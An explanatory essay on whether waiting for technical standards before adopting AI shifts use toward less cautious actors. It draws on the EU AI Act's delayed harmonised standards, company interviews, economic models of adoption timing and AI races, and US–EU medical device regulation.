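# Does waiting for standards shift AI adoption toward less cautious actors?

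## Waiting for a standard, and the claim that AI use moves elsewhere

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to build, test or manage a product or process, such as a plug or a train's brakes. Organisations whose mistakes can kill people rely heavily on standards, so many hospitals, railways and carmakers wait to use artificial intelligence until a standard for it exists or a regulator has set up a way to approve it. This practice, here called standards-gated adoption, is sometimes required by law and sometimes chosen by the user.

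Critics think the policy defeats itself. On their account the AI does not sit on a shelf while the cautious hospital waits. Another hospital buys it, or another country does, or a doctor opens it on a phone, and the newest systems end up with the people who ask for the least proof that they are safe. If that is right, caution in one place produces danger somewhere else. If it is wrong, the critics are asking medicine, rail and aviation to drop one of the habits that made their failures rare. (Fields like these, where failures can kill and operators organise their work around preventing them, are known as high-reliability sectors.)

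### Standard, law and certificate

A law binds everyone it covers, but its requirements are often general. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some of these are uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure (Annex III). Others are AI components in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). Providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify how accurate a program that reads X-rays must be.

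A standard is supposed to fill that gap. Under EU law nobody has to follow one, as Kilian, Jäck and Ebel explain in *European AI Standards* (2025). One of three recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes a harmonised standard at the request of the European Commission, which then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities must presume that a product which follows the standard meets the matching parts of the law. The European Commission, in *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, describes this "presumption of conformity" as shifting the burden of proof to the authority, which must show that the product breaks the rules.

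A certificate shows that a regulator, or a private body authorised by the state, has checked a particular product and found that it meets the requirements for sale or use. In Europe, the product then carries the CE mark. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes the intended process for high-risk AI, in which the provider tests the system against the harmonised standards, attaches the mark, and can then sell it anywhere in the EU.

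Some European product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, instead of using an outside body, if it has followed harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, lets a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keep that option only if it has also followed harmonised standards covering all of the Act's technical requirements for such systems, or substitute specifications issued by the Commission. If neither exists, the manufacturer loses the cheaper option of self-assessment as well as the guidance.

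### Why safety-critical buyers wait

In principle, a provider could go ahead without a standard and prove compliance by other means, such as legal memoranda backed by technical experts. Kilian and colleagues call this route costly and warn of a "negative presumption", where supervisors may view a company less favorably for skipping the standard, even though it was voluntary.

Buyers have their own reasons to wait for a standard, and liability is probably the strongest. After an accident, a court wants to know whether the hospital or the railway took reasonable care, and having followed the recognised standard is about the easiest answer to give. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that without a standard, the provider's own paperwork tends to become the benchmark, because courts have nothing else to refer to. A hospital in that position would be defending itself with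 a document that the seller wrote. BSI, the British standards body, appeals to this concern on its sales page for a new AI standard, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), which lists lower liability exposure among the benefits. This is a seller's promise, not evidence that the exposure falls.

Similarly, an underwriter with no loss history for a new kind of tool can at least make the policy conditional on meeting a standard. A public hospital or rail operator that buys by tender has to compare bids against written criteria, which it can take from a standard. A signalling engineer or a radiologist answers to colleagues and licensing bodies for following accepted practice, some of which is written down in standards. These motives are plausible, but the liability motive is better documented. Kilian and colleagues found companies planning to follow the high-risk rules for products outside the high-risk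 category, partly to protect themselves against claims.

Some standard also usually exists already. Carmakers have had ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, since 2024, and Britain has had BS 30440, a framework for validating AI in healthcare, since 2023. But buyers usually lack the particular standard that has legal consequences.

### The European standards that came late

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission moved it to August 2025, and they missed that too, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

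AI standards are difficult to write partly because of the technology itself. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points to systems whose behaviour is partly random, their dependence on data and immature evaluation methods. People who write standards for steel face little of this. Disputes within the committee added to the difficulty. *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, by Adam Leon Smith, describes heated arguments among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation rules and governance, as well as a tension between speed and technical quality.

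That left the EU with a law whose high-risk duties would start on 2 August 2026 and no harmonised standards for meeting them. Legislators postponed the duties through Regulation 2026/1744, which is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The Parliament held its final vote in June, so the 29 May adoption date given by European Parliament Research cannot be right. The regulation passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals, where EU legislators state their reasons, cite the late standards, missing guidance and national authorities that governments had not yet set up.

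The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, came soon afterwards. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it took effect. It covers one of the ten areas in which the Commission had requested standards, namely how a provider runs its organisation, through governance, documentation and control over the life of a system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first of a suite. It does not specify how accurate or robust a system must be, which is presumably what a hospital most wants to know, and it does not by itself reopen the self-assessment route.

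The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk requirements beyond August 2026 matters to the displacement argument because those requirements stop nobody from selling a system today. Had the date held, companies would have faced binding duties without the standards meant to help them comply, and some would probably have kept products off the European market. A European hospital that still refuses an AI tool is following its own policy or older sector law, such as the European device rules. Anyone who cites the AI Act as a case of regulation holding back use in 2026 has to identify the rule responsible.

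Under the postponement, if a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the new date, further units of the same type and model can generally follow without extra obligations or certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. A provider with a product ready in 2027 therefore has a reason to launch it before the standards arrive and then not to improve it much.

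Critics object to the delay for different reasons. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had asked for 24 months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, but the delay was sixteen months for one group of systems and twelve for the other. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay doesn't fix this.

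### What 23 companies told interviewers

The best direct evidence on how companies experience the missing standards comes from Kilian and colleagues, who interviewed 23 European organisations with between 5 and about 4,000 staff. The organisations included the language-model company Mistral, the defence company Helsing, and firms in healthcare, transport, finance, law and manufacturing. The interviews took place before either deadline had passed.

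Most of the companies thought the August 2026 deadline was impractical. They estimated that complying with a single standard typically takes twelve months, even with outside help. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI site, gives a range of six to twelve months. CEN and CENELEC were planning about 35 standards, and the expected publication date left six to eight months to comply. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating the system's performance an assessor would accept. Early-stage startups had trouble planning at all, but larger startups working in several high-risk fields had been preparing since mid-2023, even without the standards.

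Compliance costs were high for small firms. Companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 percent of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company put the cost of certification above €200,000, and legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

Healthcare AI companies said that inconsistencies between regulatory frameworks were already delaying their entry into the EU and made the United States a more attractive first market. Some transport companies were considering markets with lighter rules after finding that nearly all their dynamic systems, even route planning, might count as high-risk.

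The interviews are good evidence that regulation affects where companies launch, but much weaker evidence that *missing standards* do. The healthcare companies complained about existing rules that did not fit together, which a finished AI standard would not obviously fix. The transport companies worried about the cost of complying, which they would face with or without a standard. The interviewees were also mostly sellers, and a company that "considers" another market may never enter it. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Ebel works at the same testing company. Their interests probably conflict, since testers gain from standards and the association's members gain from delay.

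Some interviewees liked the prospect of standards. Established healthcare and legal technology firms thought regulation could build trust in their market. Defence companies, which the Act mostly exempts, saw a possible competitive advantage in following the high-risk rules anyway.

### The claim and the reply

SC World's *The deferral trap* makes a fairly pure case against waiting. It summarizes a white paper by David Mussington, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Mussington accepts that AI is opaque and can be dangerous in high-stakes settings, but he rejects the assumption that waiting is safe. In his view deferral "is not neutral", because attackers adopt useful tools on their own timetable while defenders wait for governance frameworks to mature. He expects three losses to compound: the gap in capability widens, staff never build the expertise that comes only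 from use, and the institutions that hold back let others write the standards. He recommends faster adoption under strict accountability, with independent audit records and human judgment required before consequential decisions.

The argument is serious, but much of it is about falling behind rather than displacement. A hostile state's hackers do not use more AI because a water company uses less, but the company falls behind them by being cautious. That may be a good reason to hurry, but it does not support the claim that use moves elsewhere, which needs different evidence. Kilian and colleagues come closer to the displacement claim when they warn that the European approach may shift innovation to less regulated markets.

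The reply is that waiting prevents harm and that wide adoption depends on trust. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, rules are meant to let Europeans trust what AI has to offer, so that uptake follows. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. On this view, a hospital that rushes and hurts patients may also set back adoption at other hospitals, so early use can reduce total use later.

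Defenders of waiting can also point to the Dutch tax authority, which did not wait. It used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately affecting parents from immigrant backgrounds. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that nothing external forced a correction because no published standard existed for an acceptable error rate or adequate human review. We can only guess whether a published standard for error rates would have stopped the tax authority. But the case shows that a public body in a rich country with courts and a free press can be the less cautious actor.

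Both sides could be right, in different sectors. Bengio and colleagues describe what they call an evidence dilemma for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They mean waiting to regulate while AI use continues, which is almost the opposite of a hospital waiting to use AI until there is a standard. People on both sides sometimes quote one kind of waiting as if it were the other.

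### The links in the claim

The claim that waiting hands AI to less careful users is really several claims joined together.

1. *The missing standard causes the delay.* A hospital may also lack money, staff, clean data or a product that works. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably stays below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and standards for high-risk systems can hardly explain much of a gap like that. Good evidence here would be buyers with the budget and the product in hand who start soon after the standard comes out.

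2. *Use moves instead of pausing.* The useful quantity is the displacement share, the fraction of the waiting actor's intended use that turns up somewhere else. Suppose a hospital would have run 10,000 scans a year through an AI reader. If 1,000 go through such a reader elsewhere because the hospital waited, the share is 10 percent. The other 9,000 patients get a human reader, as before.

3. *It moves to less cautious actors.* Work that goes from a careful hospital to an equally careful one abroad may annoy the first hospital's government, but it makes nobody less safe.

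4. *Harm follows, or the waiting actor loses experience and influence.* These are different losses. Expertise may well depend on use, as Mussington says. Influence over standards depends less on it, because an organisation can send people to a drafting committee without having deployed anything. Few of the companies Kilian and colleagues interviewed took an active part in the drafting, and the reasons they gave were resources and knowledge. By the study's account large firms dominate the committees, with American technology and consulting companies often in the majority. In November 2026 the EU's own watchdog asked for more openness about the process, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

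5. *The shift lasts.* Use that moves away for a year and comes back when the standard appears is a much smaller problem than a market lost for good. The European exemption for unchanged older designs is one way a temporary gap could leave a permanent mark.

The claim can hold even if the shift is temporary, since people can get hurt in a year. It is false if AI use only paused or moved to equally careful actors.

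### Where use can go

AI use can move to another country, which is the shift politicians talk about most. For example, a company may launch in the United States before Europe, so American patients get the benefits and the early errors. Launching there first doesn't necessarily mean that use has moved, because the company might have launched in both places eventually, and European patients may be no worse off than before.

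AI use can move to another firm in the same market. While a careful manufacturer holds its product back until the standard is ready, a rival interprets the law's general terms itself and starts selling. The current European grace period makes this lawful for high-risk systems under the AI Act, provided the rival complies with other applicable law.

AI use can also move to another product category, which is harder to see because the use stays in the same country and the seller may not change. A tool that would need approval as a safety component can be sold instead as an aid to convenience or efficiency. The 2026 regulation drew this line more sharply. AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Kilian and colleagues had already met engineering-simulation companies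 that were unsure of their status as their tools evolved from helping with design to controlling operations.

Last, AI use can move to an individual. For example, a nurse whose hospital has approved no AI might paste a question into a public chatbot. This unapproved use, often called shadow AI, differs from the other kinds in that the person using the tool works for the cautious organisation. The hospital's patients bear the risk, and the hospital may not know about it.

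### Measuring "less cautious"

A less cautious actor is better defined as one that demands less evidence before using AI, monitors it less afterwards, or bears less of the loss when something goes wrong. Researchers can find countable evidence of each. Defining the less cautious actor as whoever adopts first would make the claim true by definition. An organisation can also adopt early and carefully, for instance inside a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises tests before full rules apply.

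| Aspect of caution | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before use | Independent testing, prospective studies, number and variety of cases, outside review before sale | A long file may come entirely from the seller |
| Monitoring after use | Incident reports per use, time from first failure to fix or withdrawal | A careful actor finds and reports more failures, so it can look worse |
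| Cost of harm | Liability, insurance, compensation actually paid, contract terms that push risk onto the user | Strict liability on paper means little if victims cannot sue |

An actor can score well on one row and badly on another. A startup that faces ruinous lawsuits but no premarket review (a check by a regulator or authorised body before sale) may be more careful in practice than a state agency with extensive approval paperwork and no duty to compensate anyone. Caution also depends on who is adopting the AI. A hospital in a lightly regulated country may run its own trial before buying, while a doctor in a strictly regulated one consults a chatbot between patients. Ranking the two countries by their rules would wrongly rate the doctor as more cautious than the hospital.

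## Formal models of when waiting helps and when it backfires

### A break-even calculation

In the simplest case, four numbers decide whether waiting does more harm than adopting early. Let b be the risk per use when people do the work without AI, e the risk if the cautious actor adopts AI early, and l the risk when a less cautious actor uses it. The fourth number, d, is the displacement share. If the cautious actor waits, a fraction 1 − d of its intended uses go ahead without AI and the rest go to AI in less careful hands. Waiting is therefore the more dangerous choice when

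(1 − d)b + dl > e.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that radiologists working alone make 10 serious mistakes per million scans, a careful hospital that adopts an AI reader early makes 12, and a careless clinic using AI makes 20. If the hospital waits and no scans move to the clinic, waiting is safer. If a tenth of the scans move, the average under waiting rises to 11. If a fifth move, it reaches 12, the same as adopting early, so the break-even share is 0.2. In general, the break-even share is (e − b)/(l − b), where b is the mistake rate without AI, e is the careful hospital's rate with early AI, and l is the careless clinic's rate, as long as e is at least b and l is larger than e.

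The answer is sensitive to how bad the less cautious actor is. The table keeps b at 10 and varies the other two risks.

| Risk with early adoption (e) | Risk with the less cautious actor (l) | Waiting does more harm when |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | d is above 0.05 |
| 12 | 20 | d is above 0.2 |
| 12 | 14 | d is above 0.5 |
| 12 | 12 or less | never |
| 8 | 8 or more | always, unless all use moves to an actor with a risk of exactly 8 |
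| 8 | 5 | d is below 0.4 |

If early AI is already safer than people (e below b), waiting leads to more deaths even if nobody else uses the technology. Take e = 8 and l = 20, with a tenth of the scans moving. Waiting then produces 11 mistakes per million, and early adoption produces 8. Two of the three extra mistakes come from doing without a useful tool, and one comes from displacement. Those two mistakes alone can support a good case for adopting early, without evidence that any use moved.

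Displacement can also help. If a careless clinic's AI beats an unaided radiologist (l below b), patients who move there are better off than those who stay, so a hospital that waits does less harm the more of its work moves. And if early adoption at the careful hospital would be riskier than no AI, waiting is better whatever share of the work moves. In that case the careless clinic gets better results than the careful hospital would, which could happen if it has a newer system or much more practice.

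The calculation leaves out learning, which matters most in the published models, and benefits other than safety, such as shorter queues. It also treats d as fixed, though d probably grows the longer the cautious actor waits.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to model time, using the case of AI developers who hold back a model with dangerous uses, such as finding software flaws. It starts from the premise that withholding delays only people who have no other way to get something comparable, and it assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average and scattered defenders take 1.43, so after one year 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have a substitute.

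The same formula applies to a hospital's scans. If the hospital's intended uses move to the careless clinic at a rate of 0.1 a year, the displacement share reaches the break-even value of 0.2 after about 2.2 years. At a rate of 0.5 a year, it takes a little over five months. Past that point, each extra month of waiting does more harm than adopting would. At the lower rate, a hospital could therefore be right to wait one year but wrong to wait three.

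Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything. Low-skill attackers gain the most from a public release because they have almost no other way to get the capability, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Each of the four release policies in the paper is best for some choice of parameters, and how often each is best depends heavily on the parameter ranges Commey allows.

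### Does time teach, or does use?

To see why learning matters, suppose the careful hospital has a million scans a year for two years. If it adopts at once, it makes 12 mistakes in the first year. If staff and the manufacturer then fix what went wrong and it makes 8 in the second year, the total is 20.

If the hospital waits a year, the total number of mistakes depends on where the fixes come from. If they come only from the hospital's own use, it makes 10 mistakes in the first year without AI and 12 in the second with a reader it has never used, for a total of 22. That is worse than adopting now, even if no scans move to the careless clinic. If the fixes come with time, through laboratory tests or other people's reports, the hospital makes 10 mistakes and then 8, for a total of 18. Waiting is then better unless more than a fifth of the first year's scans move to the careless clinic.

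Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about this risk over time, growing more confident that there won't be a disaster as years pass without one.

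A sector should switch to the technology once its extra output today outweighs its expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how large the damage would be. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first. Adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up later, when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman also give numerical examples. They assume a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average, and that half the sectors using the technology cannot go back. Under these assumptions, the 20 percent estimate falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about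 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

Surprisingly, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because a few years' delay matters little when future gains are very large. This result depends on large damages, between one and five times a sector's output in the examples. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, adoption should still be gradual, but a faster-improving technology should spread sooner. A program that reads X-rays is probably closer to this case.

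Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators bar the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date and let less dangerous sectors choose freely. As long as firms bear less than the full damage, some version of this policy always improves on leaving them alone. Among the economic models, this is the closest to making adoption wait for standards, and they cite the EU's high-risk category as an example of the approach. But the date in the model depends on what society has learned about the risk, while a real standard arrives when a committee finishes it, which can be years earlier or later.

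The model also omits displacement. A single planner decides for everyone, so a sector that waits keeps using the old technology, and no foreign rival or impatient employee adopts the new one.

Another assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where society discovers harms only through use. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so society learns nothing if no one adopts it.

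Some numbers show how much this changes. Say that AI used everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it also does damage of 4 if it turns out to be harmful, and that the planner values next period at 90 percent of this one. Without any way to learn, the planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then switch the AI off, the threshold rises to about 39 percent. (With benefit B, damage D and discount factor δ, the threshold is (1 + δ)B/(D + δB). Gans's proposition has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own proof leads to a plus.)

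A planner who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of harm should still adopt fully. The expected loss in the first period is about 0.33, but the two-in-three chance that the AI is harmless makes the expected second-period benefit 0.6 after discounting.

That conclusion does not hold if adoption is permanent. With the same numbers and the same one-in-three chance of harm, a planner who cannot undo adoption should not start at all. A more optimistic planner, who puts the chance at one in five, should begin with a little over two-thirds of the economy instead of all of it. Gans finds that permanence makes optimists slow down to avoid getting stuck, while some pessimists start on a small scale because a trial might change their minds.

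Under lab learning, adopting early brings no extra information. If adoption is reversible, the planner goes by the current odds, and if it is permanent, an optimistic planner has a reason to hold back. This matches Acemoglu and Lensman's result, so the two papers disagree mostly about where knowledge of harm comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion that early adoption could help people learn about misuse or safe use, though it might also increase the risks.

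The kind of learning that applies probably differs by product. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for medicines, building materials and other physical products that behave in use much as they did in the test, but less well for technologies that change how people behave. An AI scan reader fits partly into each group. A hospital can check its accuracy on old scans without changing any patient's care, but that won't show whether radiologists stop looking carefully after a year of relying on it. Economists have tried to measure how much doctors learn from using heart stents.

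Immature evaluation methods are one reason the European AI standards came late. If those methods improve mainly through use, then the more organisations wait for a standard, the longer a good one will take to write. Displacement would then have an upside, since the careful hospital could learn from the careless clinic's mistakes if the clinic noticed and reported them.

People learn from waiting only if someone runs tests in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an AI company with a limited lead over its rivals, therefore distinguishes two kinds of pause. In one, the company stops research and uses all its computing power to serve customers. In the other, it moves its research computers to safety work. Similarly, a hospital learns more if it runs its own tests while it waits than if it only waits for a standard to be published.

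Organisations can also have reasons to wait that are unrelated to safety. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares waiting, running a pilot and deploying fully when AI models keep improving. It finds that the best choice depends mainly on how much of the later progress an early system can absorb. If a hospital can swap in a better model next year, it gives up little by buying now, and above a certain level of modularity immediate deployment beats both alternatives. If the hospital would be stuck with this year's model, the prospect of a better one is a reason to wait. This is a commercial version of Gans's point about reversibility.

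### RAND's simulation of self-driving cars

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known attempt to estimate how many deaths waiting would cause. It compares letting US consumers use self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

In the long run, waiting saved at best about as many lives as the permissive policy under all the conditions tested, and in some cases it saved over half a million fewer. The permissive policy also did better in the shorter term under nearly all conditions, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017).

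RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets two of the scenarios side by side:

| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at the start, compared with human drivers | 10 percent safer | nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars account for 80 percent of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

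In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than today's drivers by 2035. In the late one, they are nearly perfect when they go on sale in 2040. The cars in the two scenarios are therefore about equally safe by around 2040, and most of the half-million difference seems to come from the head start. A country takes decades to replace its cars, and a late start delays this even though buyers switch faster once it begins.

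Learning from use still matters to the overall finding. Waiting matches the early start only if the cars improve quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves consider implausible. If manufacturers could make most of the progress in simulators and with small test fleets, waiting would do much less harm.

The more important assumption is that the cars are safer than human drivers on the day they go on sale. In terms of the break-even calculation, e is below b from the start, so waiting leads to more deaths even without displacement. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the simulation's inputs, which include the growth in miles driven, the safety of ordinary cars, how fast and how far the new cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are over time, and whether owners can upgrade them. The simulation does not include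 displacement, since no input describes a driver who, refused a certified self-driving car, buys a less tested system instead. The half-million figure is therefore not evidence of displacement.

Accounting for displacement could raise or lower the estimate. If the less tested systems were more dangerous than human drivers, waiting would lead to more deaths than estimated, and if they were somewhat safer, it would lead to fewer. Only crash records can show which is true, or whether a given car on sale is 10 percent safer than a human driver. RAND notes that there was no accepted method for measuring this at the time.

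Kalra and Groves did not recommend the most permissive policy, despite their numbers. A bad crash could provoke a public backlash that stops the industry, which Kalra thought might cause the greatest loss of life. They favoured a requirement between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Their model does not include backlash, so this conclusion adds their own judgment to the simulation's results. At the time, Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up. RAND discloses this and reports that neither the spouse nor the companies involved influenced the work.

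### When rivals react

The models by Acemoglu and Lensman, by Gans, and by Kalra and Groves all leave out competition between firms. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms developing an AI product that gets better and safer the longer they work on it. The firm that releases first gets the larger share of the market. Each firm would like to wait but worries that the other will release first, so both release early. Economists call this a preemption game.

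In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. Both firms release at time 0.38, when quality is about 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A firm with no rival would wait until 2.40. The best time for society, counting the harm from poor products, is 2.64, when quality is about 0.93. A minimum quality standard fully corrects the early release, because neither firm can gain by being first with a product it isn't allowed to sell. A tax on harm closes only about 54 percent of the welfare gap. Adding firms makes the rush to release worse.

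Qi also argues that a mandatory waiting period backfires, but the paper's equations do not support this. In Qi's argument, if the regulator freezes a product when the firm announces it, as drug regulators do during review, firms announce earlier to keep their place in the queue and end up selling something worse. In the equations, however, the waiting period reduces the payoffs from going first and second by the same factor, so it does not change when firms want to announce. Quality stays at 0.32 and the product arrives later. In Qi's example, where these early products do more harm than good, the delay is a slight improvement.

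The freeze can still do harm, because the firm loses time it could have spent improving the product. Qi accepts that delays could help if regulators allowed development to continue during review. Europe's exemption for unchanged older designs also discourages improvement, though there the freeze comes after the sale.

Qi's distinction between a quality standard and a waiting period is useful for judging Europe. A finished standard specifies how good a product has to be, but while it is still in committee, firms can only wait or go without it. Qi makes roughly this point about the delays at CEN and CENELEC. Qi also notes that firms may release earlier in places where the standard does not apply. That is the displacement claim, but Qi's model does not include it, because any rule in the model covers both firms.

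The paper's payoffs allow a rough answer for a rule that covers only one of the two firms. Suppose one firm may not release before time 2.64 and the other may release at any time. The unrestricted firm no longer risks its rival releasing first, so it waits until 2.40, as a monopolist would, and takes 70 percent of the market instead of half. Use shifts to the firm without a standard, but that firm's product has a quality of about 0.91, compared with 0.32 for both firms' products in a race. This gain in quality disappears if there are several unrestricted firms, because they race each other again.

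*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an older model with a similar result. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. The model also varies the teams' enmity, meaning how much they would hate to see another team win.

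When two teams have maximum enmity, skill and risk-taking matter equally, and nobody knows how capable anyone is, each team picks a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero because winning is no longer worth the risk. If the two teams with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent.

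The finding about information does not always hold. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, publishing tends to reduce the danger, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard.

Armstrong and colleagues work out what happens when all teams follow the same strategy. Their formulas also cover the case where one of the two hostile teams openly commits to full precautions and keeps to them. The other team then needs to take fewer risks to win, and its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. This less cautious team gets the AI two times out of three, but the overall chance of disaster drops from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

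These two examples count against the idea that caution always gives the lead to a reckless actor, because a rival who has already won has less reason to hurry. But they assume that the rival believes the cautious side's commitment and that there is only one other serious competitor. They also describe developers competing for a prize. Hospitals do not race each other in the same way to buy AI that reads scans, and a nurse who opens a chatbot is not responding to anyone's release date.

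The effect of a safety standard depends partly on which companies it covers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a company that makes general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine. If regulators set a minimum safety standard only for the specialist, the general-purpose company can spend less on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. When that standard is weak, the finished product can be less safe than it would be with no rule. In one of their examples with three specialist fields, this happens in two. Suitable standards for both companies avoid the problem and can leave both better off, since each can rely on the other to do its part. A sector standard that applies only to medical software firms may therefore be less useful than it appears.

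### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The models lead to different recommendations mainly because they make different assumptions about whether using AI teaches people about its dangers, whether people can undo the harm, and whether rivals respond.

| Model | Does use teach? | Can users go back? | Do rivals react? | What follows for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | No, time does | Not in every sector | No rivals | The most dangerous sectors should wait |
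| Gans | Both cases | Both cases | No rivals | Start early if use teaches and adoption is reversible |
| Kalra and Groves | Yes, mostly | Not modelled | No rivals | Start once cars are modestly safer than people |
| Qi | No, development time does | Not modelled | Yes | Require a minimum quality from every firm |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Reduce hostility and, usually, the number of teams |
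| Commey | No | Not after public release | They look for substitutes | Depends on who can find a substitute, and how fast |

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. A hospital can in principle switch off an AI scan reader in an afternoon, but if it has stopped training junior radiologists to read scans unaided, that skill takes years to rebuild. A railway that installs a new signalling system is committed for much longer, so it has better reasons to wait. A car's software may be easy to update even if its sensors are not. In all of these cases, an organisation may be able to reverse its policy but not the injuries the policy caused.

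Rivals' reactions matter more for manufacturers than for buyers. A manufacturer that holds back a product changes its competitors' incentives, but a single hospital that delays adoption probably does not. The break-even calculation, with learning added, is therefore the better guide for the hospital.

No model here combines learning, irreversible harm and displacement to a less careful user. Commey comes closest, but the less careful users in that paper are mostly malicious attackers, while the problem for hospitals and railways is well-meaning people with weaker checks. Several inputs can be measured in principle. Hospitals can estimate b from their own records and e from a supervised trial. The hardest to estimate is probably l, because the people who monitor their AI least have the least data to report.

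## Medical devices in the United States and Europe: a comparison that reversed

Medical devices come fairly close to a test of the displacement claim. For more than 25 years, Europe required less proof than the United States before a company could sell a new heart valve or artificial hip, and companies usually brought high-risk devices to Europe first. Europe began applying stricter rules in 2021, and many companies now say they would rather launch in the United States. The companies were waiting for a regulator's approval, not for a committee to finish a standard, so the case is more direct evidence about certification than about late standards.

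### Two ways to approve a device

Congress put the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of overseeing medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, injured several thousand women (Grennan and Town 2020, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*). The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as stethoscopes, most of which go on sale without a formal review.

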